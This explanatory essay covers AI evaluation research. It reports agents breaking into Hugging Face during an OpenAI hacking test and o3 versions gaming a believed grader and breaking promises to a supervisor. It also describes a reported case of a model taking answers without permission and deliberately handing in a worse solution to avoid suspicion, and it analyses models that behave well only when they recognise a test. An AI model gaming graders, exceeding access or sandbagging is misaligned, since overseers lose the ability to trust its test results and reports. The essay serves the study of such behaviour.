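In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of its models by running many copies as agents, which carried out long tasks with software tools. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

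Many of the agents had tasks that the test's designers had accidentally made impossible. These agents found out which answer the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting that answer.

So the agents did a lot of work to satisfy a predictor that existed only in their reasoning. An agent that had only learned to submit whatever scores well would not have needed to do this. The agents resemble the borrowers who don't know the lender's formula and respond to the one they imagine.

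METR's inquiry has limits. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days, and because there were over a thousand very long records, they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their account of what the agents under investigation were trying to do also depends heavily on those agents' written reasoning.

### Is this strategy?

Reinforcement learning can explain much test gaming without assuming that the model aims at anything. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common, including any shortcut that sometimes earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that its designers rewarded. The program had no concept of a grader. Training had selected a habit that happened to coincide with high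 scores, much as a company that publishes the best of 27 scores selects a lucky model.

On the other reading, the model has learned something about graders in general, works out what the present one rewards, and does that, which is second-order conduct. The two readings predict the same behaviour as long as the grader keeps rewarding the same thing, so a high score can't show which is correct. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same. Conduct that depends on the grader should then change to fit the new belief, while a habit should stay much the same.

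Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 saved at different points in its training and trained two copies of each, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

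The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they had described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. Since the leaders' preference was always the opposite of the grader's, a model that mainly followed the leaders would have shown a gap in the other direction.

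Højmark and colleagues checked whether further training had only made the model more easily swayed by documents of any kind. They ran similar experiments on coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, and compared the grader's influence with that of other authorities. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose during training, though the increase was larger in some tests than in others. When two other authorities disagreed in the documents, the difference in their influence changed comparatively little.

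Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because telling a model what the grader wants could spoil the experiment. In one example, a model appeared loyal to the user, but it had reasoned that it should follow the user's preference because graders would reward that. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so the examples show that a model can game even a test for gaming, but not how often this happens.

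These results support the second reading for the late version of o3. They are weaker evidence about models on sale, because the versions in the experiment had no safety training. In the promise test, both sets of documents also lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because reading so much about honesty had its own effect.

Defenders of the first reading can reply that training may have selected a broader habit, "find out what is being scored and do it", in the same blind way that it selected running to the right. That may well be how the conduct arose, but a model that uses its beliefs about the grader to produce whatever the grader would reward is no longer giving a fixed response to the task. Test designers have to treat this conduct as strategy, because it will change as soon as the model learns that the grader has changed, without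 any further training.

The experiment doesn't show why the model follows the grader. The model may pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish these motives, which could lead to very different behavior when no grader is present. They also report a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model that looks more like planning than habit. A model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a single case, and it rests on what the model wrote about its own reasons.

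### Why a test the model can recognise predicts less

Suppose a steady model always behaves well, and a two-faced model behaves well only when it recognises a test. A developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be either kind. If a two-faced model would always recognise the test, both kinds pass, and the chance that the new model is steady stays at 50% after a pass. If a two-faced model would recognise the test only 5% of the time, a single pass raises that chance to about 95%.

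This calculation does not assume that the two-faced model has a plan. The model may have learned to respond one way to text that looks like a test and another way to everything else. If the model does act strategically, how often it is tested also matters. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides when to check and the other decides when to break the rules.

Suppose a model would gain 1 by misbehaving on an ordinary task and lose 9 by misbehaving on a test. If one task in ten is a test and the model can't distinguish tests from ordinary tasks, its expected gain and expected loss from misbehaving are both 0.9, so testing slightly more often would deter it. If it can distinguish them, it behaves well on every test and misbehaves on every ordinary task, however many tests there are, so its perfect test record doesn't predict its behavior on ordinary tasks.

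Suppose the tester loses 1 point for each test and 20 points for each act of misconduct on an untested task. If the model recognises tests, the tester does best by testing every task, losing 1 point per task. If the model cannot recognise tests and the tester reliably tests just over a tenth of tasks, the model behaves well on every task, and the tester's loss falls to about 0.1 points per task.

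But a tester who follows that policy never catches anything, so they will be tempted to save money by stopping. If the model predicts this, the two end up in a mixed equilibrium where the tester checks one task in ten and the model misbehaves on one in twenty, just often enough to make a test worth its cost. The tester's average cost is then 1 per task, the same as if they tested every task. Like the lender who promises not to refit, the tester gains from unannounced tests only if the promise to keep running them is believable.

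It is uncertain whether a language model has anything to lose in this sense. If its conduct is only a habit, more frequent tests won't deter it, but they will still reveal the habit if they look enough like ordinary use. Realistic tests are therefore a good idea whether the model acts from habit or strategy, whereas surprise can deter only a strategic one.

### Tests that look like ordinary use

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing the last answer, and having a new model write its own. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 which conversations came from a test, it picked 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and almost 100% of those from traditional tests.

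A hypothetical model that sorted conversations in the same way, but behaved well only in those it took for tests, would show almost no misconduct in a traditional test. It would misbehave in 94.6% of real conversations, and the simulation would give an estimate of 94.9%. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 is such a model, but the example shows how much the choice of test could matter.

The simulation's forecasts have also been fairly accurate. OpenAI used it to predict how often several models would misbehave in 20 ways, and recorded the predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results. Across all the models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol did very little metagaming in simulated conversations, although it did much more in some other tests.

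Agents are harder to test in this way because they act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools an agent would use. At first, a judge trying to tell simulated records from real ones was fooled only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave that model the original files and examples of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

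Some misconduct is too rare for the method to find. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, and a single disastrous act by an agent might be far rarer than that. Testers still need to construct dangerous situations, which are the ones a model can most easily recognise as tests. OpenAI also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of misconduct, and that reasoning may become less informative.

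Outsiders have a further problem, because the real conversations are private. OpenAI tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. Independent testers can therefore make a rough forecast, but the developer has the best data for the test and also the most to gain from a good result.

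Even a perfect copy of last month's conversations will differ from next month's, because people ask a more capable model for different things and find uses for it that its developer didn't foresee. OpenAI lists this difference among the method's sources of error and reduces it by using the most recent conversations available. These users have no stake in the test and may never have heard of it, but their ordinary reactions to a new model can make the test's forecast wrong.
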